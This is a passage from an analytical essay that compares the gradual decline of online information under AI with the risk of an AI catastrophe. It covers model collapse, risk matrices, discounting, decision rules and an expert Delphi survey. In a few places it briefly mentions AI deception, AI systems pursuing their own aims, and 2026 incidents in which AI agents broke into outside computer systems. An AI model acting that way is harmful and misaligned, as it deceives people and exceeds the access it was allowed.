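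Robbins is right that even a small steady contribution keeps knowledge from falling to zero, but the loss could still be severe. Suppose we use the numbers in the table and an AI accuracy of 0.7, and older experts add in each round about a thousandth of what everyone's learning used to add. People would then be right about general questions 54% of the time, down from 99%.

The argument also depends on a continuing supply of experts. Older people have expertise only if they practised when they were young. If AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, there may be nobody to replace today's experts when they retire. Robbins wants employers to create posts in which senior practitioners check AI output over many years and turn the errors they find into better standards and training material. These posts would preserve the knowledge of today's experts for longer, but a profession would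 still need a way to train the next ones.

Kallel and El Louadi offer a more general reason for optimism, which is that societies have adapted each time people feared a new technology would damage the mind. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and people later worried about printing, the telephone and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi treat this record as a reason to start with a lower estimate of the danger, but they add that writing stores the results of reasoning, while an AI agent can do the reasoning itself.

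### When AI learns from AI

Model collapse is a separate problem from knowledge collapse, since it concerns what AI systems learn rather than what people learn. In 2024, Shumailov and co-authors found that models got worse when each generation trained on the output of the one before. Later that year, Gerstgrasser and co-authors found that developers could avoid this by keeping the old data and adding the new text to it.

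A simple case shows why keeping the old data helps so much. Suppose a program estimates an average from 100 real measurements, then generates 100 new numbers around that estimate for the next program to learn from.

- If each program sees only the latest 100 numbers, every generation adds a fresh error to the ones it inherits. The variance of the error is ten times the original after ten generations and a hundred times after a hundred.
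- If each program sees all the numbers so far, the latest batch is only a tenth of the total by the tenth generation. The variance of the error grows by 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 of the original, and never exceeds about 1.65 times the original.

The web is closer to the second case, because most old pages stay online when new ones appear. More recent results also suggest that the mix of human and AI text matters more than whether any AI text is present. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Kang and co-authors (2025) as evidence that synthetic text is useful mainly as a supplement to real data, and that training only on text from models can worsen performance. Developers who keep good human data can therefore avoid the worst of model collapse, at least for subjects that don't change quickly.

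That would protect companies' AI systems without necessarily protecting the web. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) presents a simulation that links the size and quality of an online archive, the skill of people and AI systems, and the number of questions people put to AI. In one run, AI systems that learned heavily from human feedback kept improving while the quality of the archive fell and human skill stagnated.

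The simulation also produces a full collapse in a case where AI writes ten times as much as people for a given level of activity and people learn more from AI answers than from the archive. As people lose skill, they ask the AI more questions, and more poor AI text enters the archive. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, find a similar turning point in a simpler model, where human thinking and data quality both decline once reliance on AI is heavy enough. They describe their model as conceptual and have not validated it against real societies. Both papers show that the feedback could produce a collapse, but not how close the real web is to one.

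### Filters, labels and archives

Search engines and AI companies might be able to repair the damage by keeping bad pages from readers, without removing them from the web. Email is an encouraging precedent, because spammers never stopped sending junk, but filters now keep most of it out of people's inboxes.

Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulation gives some support to this idea. When they raised the accuracy that AI text needed to enter the archive from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the archive ended up smaller but better, and the AI systems that trained on it became more skilled. They also report that a strict filter prevented collapse when AI wrote more than people did. That result is less convincing because, compared with the run that collapsed, this one also had a rate of human contributions five times as high and a rate of AI contributions 40% lower. The filter may have helped, but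 we can't tell how much from this comparison.

Filtering the web is also harder than filtering email. Most people can recognise and report junk mail, but a reader may not notice that a well-written page about a medicine is wrong. A filter that removed all AI text would discard accurate translations and summaries too. Filters mainly protect readers, and hiding some bad pages from search results does not restore the income a newspaper has lost to AI answers.

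Provenance records show who made something and how it has changed since. They let readers check a source and help developers keep human-written text in their training data, without anyone having to judge whether each page is true. But they work best when publishers attach them from the start. Someone who finds an anonymous page from 2024 may never be able to find out who wrote it, so some loss of traceability is permanent.

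Archives preserve what people have already written. Developers can use pages saved before 2022 as a clean source of human-written text, and historians can use them as a record of what people knew.

But an archive gets out of date. Suppose people in the model had a perfect record of general knowledge and then stopped learning. With the same numbers as before, they would be right about general questions only 68% of the time after ten rounds, because the world would have changed. In reality, an archive of mathematics would go out of date much more slowly, but old medical advice could be badly wrong within months during a new epidemic.

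### What an archive can't restore

Recovery also requires people who can use the archive and add to it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that relying on AI can keep people from learning skills and weaken those they already have. They add that the risk depends on how people use AI, and that basic mental abilities may be more resilient. An often-cited laboratory experiment by Kosmyna and co-authors (2025) found that many people who wrote essays with ChatGPT couldn't quote from them afterwards. But Kallel and El Louadi rightly call this weak evidence, since the study was small and short, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

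The knowledge collapse model leaves out this kind of damage. In the model, each new generation learns as easily as the last, which is one reason recovery was so quick in the invented example. Suppose again that nobody learns anything for 50 rounds, but that people also lose so much skill that the same effort adds only a tenth as much to shared knowledge. When the AI advice stops, people recover only enough to be right about general questions 80% of the time. After 100 rounds without learning, shared knowledge does not recover at all.

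A permanent loss becomes much more likely if people lose the ability to learn as well as the incentive to do so. This is a reason to protect apprenticeships, laboratories and basic training even in fields where AI already gives better answers than most beginners. It also means that a society could become unable to recover while its archives were still intact.

Closed news organisations are also hard to restore. A new owner can reopen a local paper, but will not get back the reporters who knew which officials to call, or the readers who had learned to trust them. The years without coverage also leave a permanent gap, because later reporters may have no way to find out what a council decided or what the witnesses to a crime saw if nobody recorded it at the time. These losses are partly irreversible, but most fall far short of destroying humanity's prospects.

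The loss would become existential only if it happened almost everywhere. Kallel and El Louadi observe that training and licensing differ between countries, so one country could lose its expertise in a field while another kept it. The country that lost it could then import knowledge and teachers, although it might depend on the other for a long time. Humanity could not recover from extinction this way because no one would be left to help.

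That protection would weaken if the whole world relied on the same few AI systems. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. When the system updated too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improved learning across settings. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every setting studied. Replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one subject.

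## How scoring methods change the order

Even if researchers knew exactly how fast information quality online was declining and whether anyone could repair it, people could still disagree about whether the decline was worse than an AI catastrophe, because the same facts can be scored in several ways.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A slow harm is 80% likely and would do 2 units of damage a year for five years. A disaster has a 1% chance of happening in those five years and would do 1,000 units of damage once. The units could be deaths, dollars or anything else, as long as they are the same for both harms. Each later row changes one thing from the first row.

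| Method or assumption | Slow harm | Disaster | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm over five years | 0.8 × 2 × 5 = 8 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Disaster |
| The disaster is half as likely | 8 | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | Slow harm |
| The slow harm lasts thirty years | 0.8 × 2 × 30 = 48 | 10 | Slow harm |
| The disaster's loss includes future generations | 8 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | Disaster |
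| Worst case instead of expected harm | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1,000 | Disaster |

Halving the disaster's probability is a small change compared with how much experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the highest quarter of the AI experts' estimates were at least 48 times as high as the lowest quarter.

The thirty-year row is less fair than it looks because it counts the slow harm over thirty years but the risk of disaster over only five. If the disaster had a 1% chance in every five-year period, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be 5.9%. Its expected harm would then be about 59, again higher than that of the slow harm. The row makes sense only if the danger of a disaster passes after five years while the slow harm continues, for example because people learn to control AI but never repair the web.

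A loss of a million units fits only a disaster that ends humanity, because future generations would still exist after any other. Bostrom's calculation would justify a much larger number. At this scale, the slow harm would matter mainly as a risk factor for extinction. If it raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.1%, that would add 1,000 units to its score of 8.

Scoring by worst case ranks the disaster above the slow harm, even if the slow harm lasts thirty years and does 60 units of damage. The slow harm would have to last more than 500 years to rank higher.

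### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. The matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and an assessor finds the cell that fits each hazard.

A mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work that uses an American military matrix. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but the first machine gets a medium rating because an ounce is a negligible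 spill, while the second gets a high one. The small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

The decline of the web resembles the first machine because each bad page does very little harm, but there are many of them. An assessor who rated the severity of one page would make the same mistake. Rating a whole year's damage would avoid it, so the matrix is only part of the cause.

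The military matrix could also put the two harms in either order. It rates a catastrophic event high if the event is "remote" and medium if it is "improbable". It rates a marginal harm high if the harm is "frequent" and medium if it is "probable". Two people could have the same numbers in mind but describe them with different words, and so get different orders. The disaster comes first if it is called remote and the decline probable, and the decline comes first if they are called improbable and frequent.

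Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can be worse than guessing when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, as with these two harms. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a grid of four cells. A hazard is low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75:

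| Invented hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Disaster | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Something in between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

The slow harm and the disaster get the same rating, although one is nearly twice as large as the other. The hazard in between is the largest of the three but gets the lowest rating. With these settings, every hazard rated medium is smaller than every hazard rated low, so choosing by coin toss would work better than following the ratings.

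Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. More severe infections were rarer (a correlation of −0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The error Cox predicted appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand, a problem that Cox calls range compression. The researchers concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

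Range compression, where a scale gives very different losses the same rating, distorts this comparison badly. If the top severity category starts at 1,000 units of loss, a disaster gets the same rating whether it causes a loss of 1,000 units or a million. The Delphi study's examples of a catastrophic outcome start at 1 million deaths, so that category would also give a million deaths and human extinction the same rating.

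Some organisations try to get finer distinctions by giving each category a number and multiplying the numbers. Krisper objects that the numbers are only labels. Suppose the slow harm gets 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and the disaster gets 1 and 5. The slow harm scores 10 and the disaster scores 5. But severity scales often number their levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, to show that each level is much worse than the one before. On that scale, the slow harm would still score 10, but the disaster would score 16.

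Krisper would replace matrices with real quantities, with ranges to show uncertainty. This would solve the problem of the leaking machines, since anyone can measure fuel. For an AI catastrophe, the range of probabilities would be so wide that either harm could rank higher. A range is still better than a coloured cell, because readers could see how little the assessors knew.

Better design can help people read a matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version with cells that get bigger as the risk increases, and the UK government used this version in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used it to compare risks got 11 out of 18 questions right. It is harder to check whether the ratings are right. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, say that even weather services, which issue warnings all the time, lack objective ways to evaluate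 them. Ratings of catastrophic AI risk are harder still to check, because there will never be that many AI catastrophes to compare them with.

### Discounting

Discounting gives a harm less weight the later it happens. At a yearly rate r, a loss of L units in t years counts as L / (1 + r)ᵗ today. Economists often build the rate from two parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, or how much less people count simply because they live later, g is the rate of economic growth, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With no pure time preference, growth of 2% and an η of 1.5, the discount rate is 3%.

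At a 3% discount rate, the expected harm of the five-year slow harm falls only from 8 to 7.3, because it starts now. The disaster's expected harm falls from 10 to 5.5 if it would happen in twenty years. The slow harm then ranks higher, and it would do so if the disaster were more than about ten years away. Discounting doesn't always favour the slower of two harms, because the result depends on when the losses occur. It also reduces the thirty-year slow harm, from 48 to 31.

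Discounting can greatly reduce the weight given to future generations. If the disaster's million units of harm are spread evenly over a thousand years, an annual discount rate of 3% cuts the expected harm from 10,000 units to about 330, while a rate of 0.1% leaves about 6,300. The disaster still ranks well above the loss of information quality at both rates, because the harm from its first few decades is enough to put it there.

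The standard objection to discounting is that it treats people as less important because they are born later. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. The growth term doesn't justify this, because it is about money. A richer person may care less about losing $100, but not about dying. The term also depends on the economy continuing to grow. A catastrophe or a collapse of shared knowledge could make people poorer, and the same formula would then give later losses more weight.

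A better reason to discount future lives is that those people might never exist. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom has much the same effect as a discount rate, since a 20% risk of extinction per century is about 0.22% a year. Someone who thinks that all lives matter equally could accept such a rate, but it would be a forecast about survival, and anyone ranking the two harms should present it as one.

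### Worst-case rules

Calculating expected harm requires probabilities, and people facing deep uncertainty can't agree on them or on how to calculate them. Brown and Cox (2011) give one reason in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Terrorists study their targets' defences before deciding what to do, so the probability of an attack depends partly on how others have prepared for it. The same applies to people who might use AI to make weapons, and to propagandists who change their methods when a platform blocks the old ones.

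The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would rank AI catastrophe as the greater harm, which is a problem for critics who distrust extinction probabilities, such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Their conclusion therefore depends on their separate argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

But maximin has serious faults too. It gives a one-in-a-trillion disaster the same weight as a likely one, so the order depends on which disasters people think to include. It may also fail to rank one harm above the other. The decline of online information could, at worst, lead to a permanent dictatorship or a war that nobody survives, and anyone who counts an extreme scenario for AI catastrophe should count one for this decline as well.

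The rule also works badly for choosing between safety programmes. A programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% gets no credit from maximin, because the worst outcome stays the same. A programme earns credit only if it makes the worst outcome less bad, however slightly, as in this invented case:

| Programme | Loss if no disaster happens | Loss if the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
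| Clean up the web | 1 | 1,000 |
| Prepare for the disaster | 10 | 999 |

Maximin favours preparing for the disaster because that lowers the worst-case harm from 1,000 units to 999. It would do so even if the disaster were extremely unlikely, although the alternative reduces harm by 9 units in the ordinary case.

A rule called minimax regret avoids this result. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Cleaning up the web has a largest regret of 1 and preparing for the disaster has a largest regret of 9, so the rule selects the web programme. However, regret depends on which options are available. If someone proposed a third programme that would cut the disaster's loss to 500 but do nothing for the web, the web programme's largest regret would rise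 to 500, and the rule would no longer select it.

### Weighted scoring

Another approach scores each harm on several criteria and adds up the scores. The best-known dispute about it concerns drugs. Nutt, King and Phillips (2010), in *Drug harms in the UK*, describe a one-day workshop in which experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. The method worked as follows:

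1. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, with 0 for no harm.
2. The experts compared the step from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same step on another, asking how big the difference in harm was and how much they cared about it. This is called swing weighting.
3. They scaled the weights to add up to 100. Harm to users received 46 and harm to others 54.
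4. They multiplied each score by its weight and added the results.

Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. This caused controversy because alcohol is legal. The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classification.

Nutt and colleagues tested how far the weights would have to move to change which drug ranked first. Based on their published totals, alcohol scores about 57 out of 100 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others before weighting, while crack scores about 80 and 31. Crack therefore overtakes alcohol if harm to users gets more than about 69% of the weight. That is a large increase from the 46% they gave it, but someone who thinks drug policy should mainly protect users might well want it.

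Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that no amount of research could make a ranking of drugs by harm objective. Experts can estimate how many people a drug kills, but weighing those deaths against crime requires a value judgment, and the experts' values may differ from the public's.

They also found that Nutt and colleagues rated harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly as a total for the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 and the party drug GHB scored 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing the slow decline in online information with an AI catastrophe. The decline looks trivial per person but huge in total, so adding a per-person score to a total would produce a number with no clear meaning.

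Adding weighted scores can also fail when one harm makes another worse, because a sum leaves out the interaction between them. Caulkins and colleagues point out that an addictive but harmless drug is no more worrying than water, and that a poison nobody wants to take is not much of a social problem. The danger comes from the combination of addictiveness and harm. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk has the same structure, because distrust does most of its damage when something else has already gone wrong.

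According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", and that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to a single point on a scale when they classify it. This is a fair defence of making the judgments explicit, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a harm score is the wrong basis for the decision. Caulkins and colleagues argue that governments choose between policies, so they need to know how much harm a ban would prevent, not how much harm a drug does now. By the same argument, a severity score for the decline of the web doesn't show whether a programme to repair it is worth the money.

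An American panel later used the same method to score 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Fentanyl, which the British panel had not scored, came first with 90 points, and alcohol came fifth with 73 (Broman et al., 2026). The two panels' results were close for the drugs they both scored (a correlation of 0.87), so the method is fairly consistent when similar experts use it. Broman et al. acknowledge that "data cannot provide weights" and suggest asking politicians, police and people who use drugs for their own weights.

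The American experts also counted the number of users when they scored harm to users. Phillips, who worked on both studies, told them that earlier panels had done the same. But the British paper says its scores for harm to users show individual harm, so even people close to the method can disagree about what a score meant.

The choice of other hazards on the list can reverse the order as well. In the earlier invented comparison, a bad decline of the web killed 600,000 people and left 5 billion without reliable information, while the sudden disaster killed 5 million and left 10 million without it. Give deaths 60% of the weight and information 40%:

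| Hazards on the list | Bad decline | Sudden disaster |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 47 | 60 |
| These two and extinction | 25 | 0.1 |

Adding extinction changes what a score of 100 means. Five million deaths were the most on the list and scored 100, but once 8 billion deaths score 100, five million score less than 0.1. The disaster then ranks below the decline, even though neither has changed. Swing weighting should prevent this, because the experts must reset the weights for the longer scale. They can easily make the error if they choose weights by asking only how important deaths are in general.

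### Deliberative ranking

Criteria can also be combined without numerical weights. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method in which groups of ordinary people make the final judgment. Experts define the risks and decide which attributes matter, such as the number of deaths or how well scientists understand the danger. They describe each risk on a summary sheet with the same layout, and the groups discuss the sheets and rank the risks. The researchers tested the method on an invented middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

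In a later test, 218 risk managers ranked the risks at the same imaginary school, judging each risk as a whole. They also weighted the attributes separately, and the researchers calculated a second ranking from those weights. The two rankings agreed reasonably well. Different groups also produced similar orders, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This is encouraging, but everyone had the same sheets, so some of the agreement may reflect how the experts described the risks.

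The method has also been used for harder comparisons. RAND's *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* applies it to accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security adapted it to threats as different as terrorism, counterfeit goods and invasive species. The department looked for agreement on which threats stood out, which is easier to reach than agreement on a complete ranking.

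To handle the slow decline and the sudden disaster, the sheets would need several things that a school's risks did not require:

- **Time.** Each sheet should give the losses for the same periods, perhaps five, thirty and a hundred years, and the chance that people could repair the damage.
- **Disputed probabilities.** A single figure for extinction would hide most of the disagreement. The sheet could give the range and the main reasons for the high and low estimates.
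- **Missing data.** The sheet would have to distinguish measurements of what bad information costs from guesses.
- **Links between the risks.** If bad information makes a catastrophe more likely, the experts must decide which sheet includes that extra risk, or the groups will count it twice.
- **People who can't attend.** Future generations would bear most of the loss from extinction, and somebody would have to describe their interests.

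The experts would also have to decide how finely to divide the harms. False medical advice, unreliable election news and the closure of local newspapers might each rank below a catastrophe if they are listed on separate sheets, but together they might rank above it if they are combined on one sheet. The groups should probably see both versions.

Deliberation wouldn't remove disagreements about values, but it would let people see the numbers before deciding how much each one mattered. It would be particularly useful to record how opinions changed when the group saw a different time period or probability.

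### What a ranking should disclose

Anyone who publishes a ranking of the two harms should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate it. For a ranking by expected harm, that includes the value of each input at which the order would change. These are the values for the first row of the worked example, where the disaster leads by 10 to 8:

| Choice | Value in the example | The slow harm leads if |
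|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% in five years | It is below 0.8% |
| Loss from the disaster | 1,000 units | It is below 800 units |
| Cost of the slow harm | 2 units a year | It is above 2.5 units a year |
| Duration of the slow harm | Five years | It is longer than six years and three months |
| Discount rate | None | It is 3% and the disaster is more than about ten years away |

The slow harm's probability isn't in the table because even certainty would only produce a tie.

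Some scoring choices can't be reduced to a single number that readers can adjust, so the publisher should explain them. It should define both harms and say whether "disaster" means millions of deaths or extinction, where the probabilities came from, whether small losses to many people add up, and whether future generations count. If the method uses weights, readers need to know who chose them and what the best and worst scores stood for. The publisher should also say whether the score for declining information quality includes its effect on the chance of a catastrophe, and whether the ranking shows which harm is worse or where to spend the next million dollars.

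## What expert surveys and laws rank highest

Few surveys have asked experts to compare AI risks with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The researchers published the results, data and severity scale in June 2026. The study gives a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as examples of a catastrophe. The experts rated false information almost as severe as AI systems with dangerous capabilities but considerably less likely to cause a catastrophe, so either side of the dispute could cite the study.

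### How the Delphi study worked

The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. The researchers invited 826 people directly, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. They found the other participants through a public form and professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts.

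Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Two of the listed authors work at the bank, but many people on the list only took part as experts.

The survey had these parts:

1. Experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24, which the researchers took from the MIT repository.
2. For each of those risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030.
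3. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective measures.
4. They could revise their answers in the second and third rounds. In all, 214 people finished all three.
5. In a separate question, experts in every field saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most.

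The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated the mean severity. They also asked who was most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

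### What the experts answered

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, followed by two other information risks.

| Risk | Experts in that field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | Outside the top five |
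| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 21.6% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception, weapons design and hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

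False information ranks fifth by mean severity, 0.05 points behind the leaders. It ranks eighth at best by chance of catastrophe, behind the four other risks at the top of the table, AI systems that pursue their own goals (about 17%), environmental harm and governance failure. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade press report, gives 17% and 14% for the last two. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe unless the reader switches it to mean severity, so two readers could see different rankings.

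The gap between the chances given for dangerous capabilities and false information is probably not just an accident of which experts took part, even though the two intervals overlap slightly, between 16.9% and 18.1%. If separate groups of experts had rated the two risks, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 2 to 15 percentage points. This is approximate because some people rated both. The intervals don't account for the possibility that most of the experts are wrong in the same direction.

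Two risks can have nearly the same mean severity but very different chances of catastrophe. In this example, the first row and the means match the published results, and the other figures are invented.

| Level of harm | False information | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 12.8% | 21.5% |
| Severe (4) | 36% | 30% |
| Substantial (3) | 36% | 29% |
| Minor (2) | 13% | 15% |
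| Negligible (1) | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Mean severity | 3.44 | 3.49 |

If a catastrophic outcome kills 5 million people, a severe one 100,000 and a substantial one 50, the expected deaths are about 676,000 for false information and 1.1 million for dangerous capabilities. Expected deaths are over 60% higher for dangerous capabilities, but mean severity is only 1.5% higher, because the step from severe to catastrophic is no bigger on the severity scale than the step from negligible to minor.

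The experts estimate that mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and, according to PPC Land, to 7% for false information. The first risk is about 1.7 times the second with or without mitigations. The experts may have imagined quite different policies, because the researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short.

On the top-three question, loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous capabilities, and the disinformation and influence category came slightly ahead of both. This looks more favourable to people worried about information, but only 5.2 percentage points, or at most 14 people, separate first place from fifth. The shares also depend on how the researchers divided up the risks, because experts worried about information could choose between several categories. Between 22% and 44% of experts picked disinformation,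 loss of consensus reality or both, while between 27% and 48% picked weapons, dangerous capabilities or both.

PPC Land's article on the study misreports two of its results. It names fraud and scams as the most common concern, but the most common was weapons and cyberattacks. It also lists false information among the concerns tied at 22%, in place of loss of consensus reality.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, a widely quoted finding that is also easy to misread. These chances can't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more. The experts were not estimating that combined chance, and the risks are closely connected. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

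### What counted as catastrophic

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, four of which appear below. MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, says experts were supposed to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Misinformation that harms thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
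| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation and unrest | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

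An outcome can reach the top level through financial losses alone. If bad information cost five billion people $20 each over the five years, the total would be $100 billion, and an expert who followed the instructions would have to call it catastrophic. Few people would consider that loss, $4 a year per person, to be as bad as a million deaths.

One expert who commented on false information treated $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as the catastrophic level and said that losses from scams already exceed it. Fraud and scams had their own category, so this expert probably counted some losses that others counted there.

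The scale also classes a worldwide inability to tell fact from fiction as catastrophic, its top level, even if nobody dies from it. But widespread misinformation campaigns count as minor under democratic norms. Someone who expected the web to get steadily worse could justify almost any rating by choosing which description to apply.

The researchers acknowledge several of these problems. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any severity level.

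### Why the study does not settle the question

The 24 risks do not include the gradual decline of online information. They do include false information, defined as falsehoods that AI systems inadvertently produce or spread, and loss of consensus reality, defined as personalised misinformation that keeps people in separate "filter bubbles". Neither definition fits well when a programmer can no longer find public answers to a question, or when a town's newspaper closes.

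The experts did not all keep to the definitions, so the scores combine judgments about several different things. One expert described loss of consensus reality as AI flooding the world with low-quality or fake information, so that people can't agree on what is true. That is quite close to information degradation, but it leaves out most of the personalisation in the official definition. Another included wars and trade disputes in the same category, arguing that disagreement about facts causes conflict and weakens the cooperation that prevents catastrophes. This resembles the argument that bad information is a risk factor.

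Other experts doubted that AI would add much harm. One wrote that the extra damage to the public has a ceiling, because people already have limited knowledge and get false information from television and other established sources. Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly argued that demand for falsehoods is limited. The average score doesn't show how many experts thought this way.

The five-year horizon is also short for a slow harm. The researchers chose it because experts could judge current trends over that period and a longer one would have added uncertainty. If the web declines over thirty years and the damage is equal every year, a five-year survey covers a sixth of the total. If the damage starts at zero and grows steadily, the survey covers only a thirty-sixth. The chance of a catastrophe may also grow as AI improves, so the survey could understate both harms. It also does not show whether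 people could repair the web after 2030.

Another problem is that different people rated different risks. At most 71 people rated false information, while about 120 rated dangerous capabilities, so at least about 49 of the second group never rated the first. The researchers acknowledge that someone who has spent years studying a danger may think it more serious than an outsider would. The difference could also arise because the outsider knows less about the danger. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw the full list, but its results still depend on who joined the panel. About 44% of the experts reported expertise in dangerous capabilities and 41% in loss of consensus reality, compared with 26% in false information.

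The probabilities are higher than those in most forecasts of mass death. The Delphi study cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI disaster killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe fits those estimates only if most of it comes from smaller disasters. Parfit's argument about extinction gives no reason to rank smaller disasters far above everything else, so even an accurate figure of 21.5% would help little with the comparison that matters most to people who fear extinction.

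The experts also answered before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Those incidents might have raised their ratings of dangerous capabilities, but many of the newer measurements of AI content on the web came out after the survey too.

The study also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so its ranking is not a list of priorities.

### Other expert surveys

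The World Economic Forum surveys business leaders, academics and officials about threats of every kind. Its *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk over two years. Over ten years, they ranked fifth and extreme weather ranked first.

In the 2026 edition, based on the views of about 1,300 people, the order depends on the time horizon again:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
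|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
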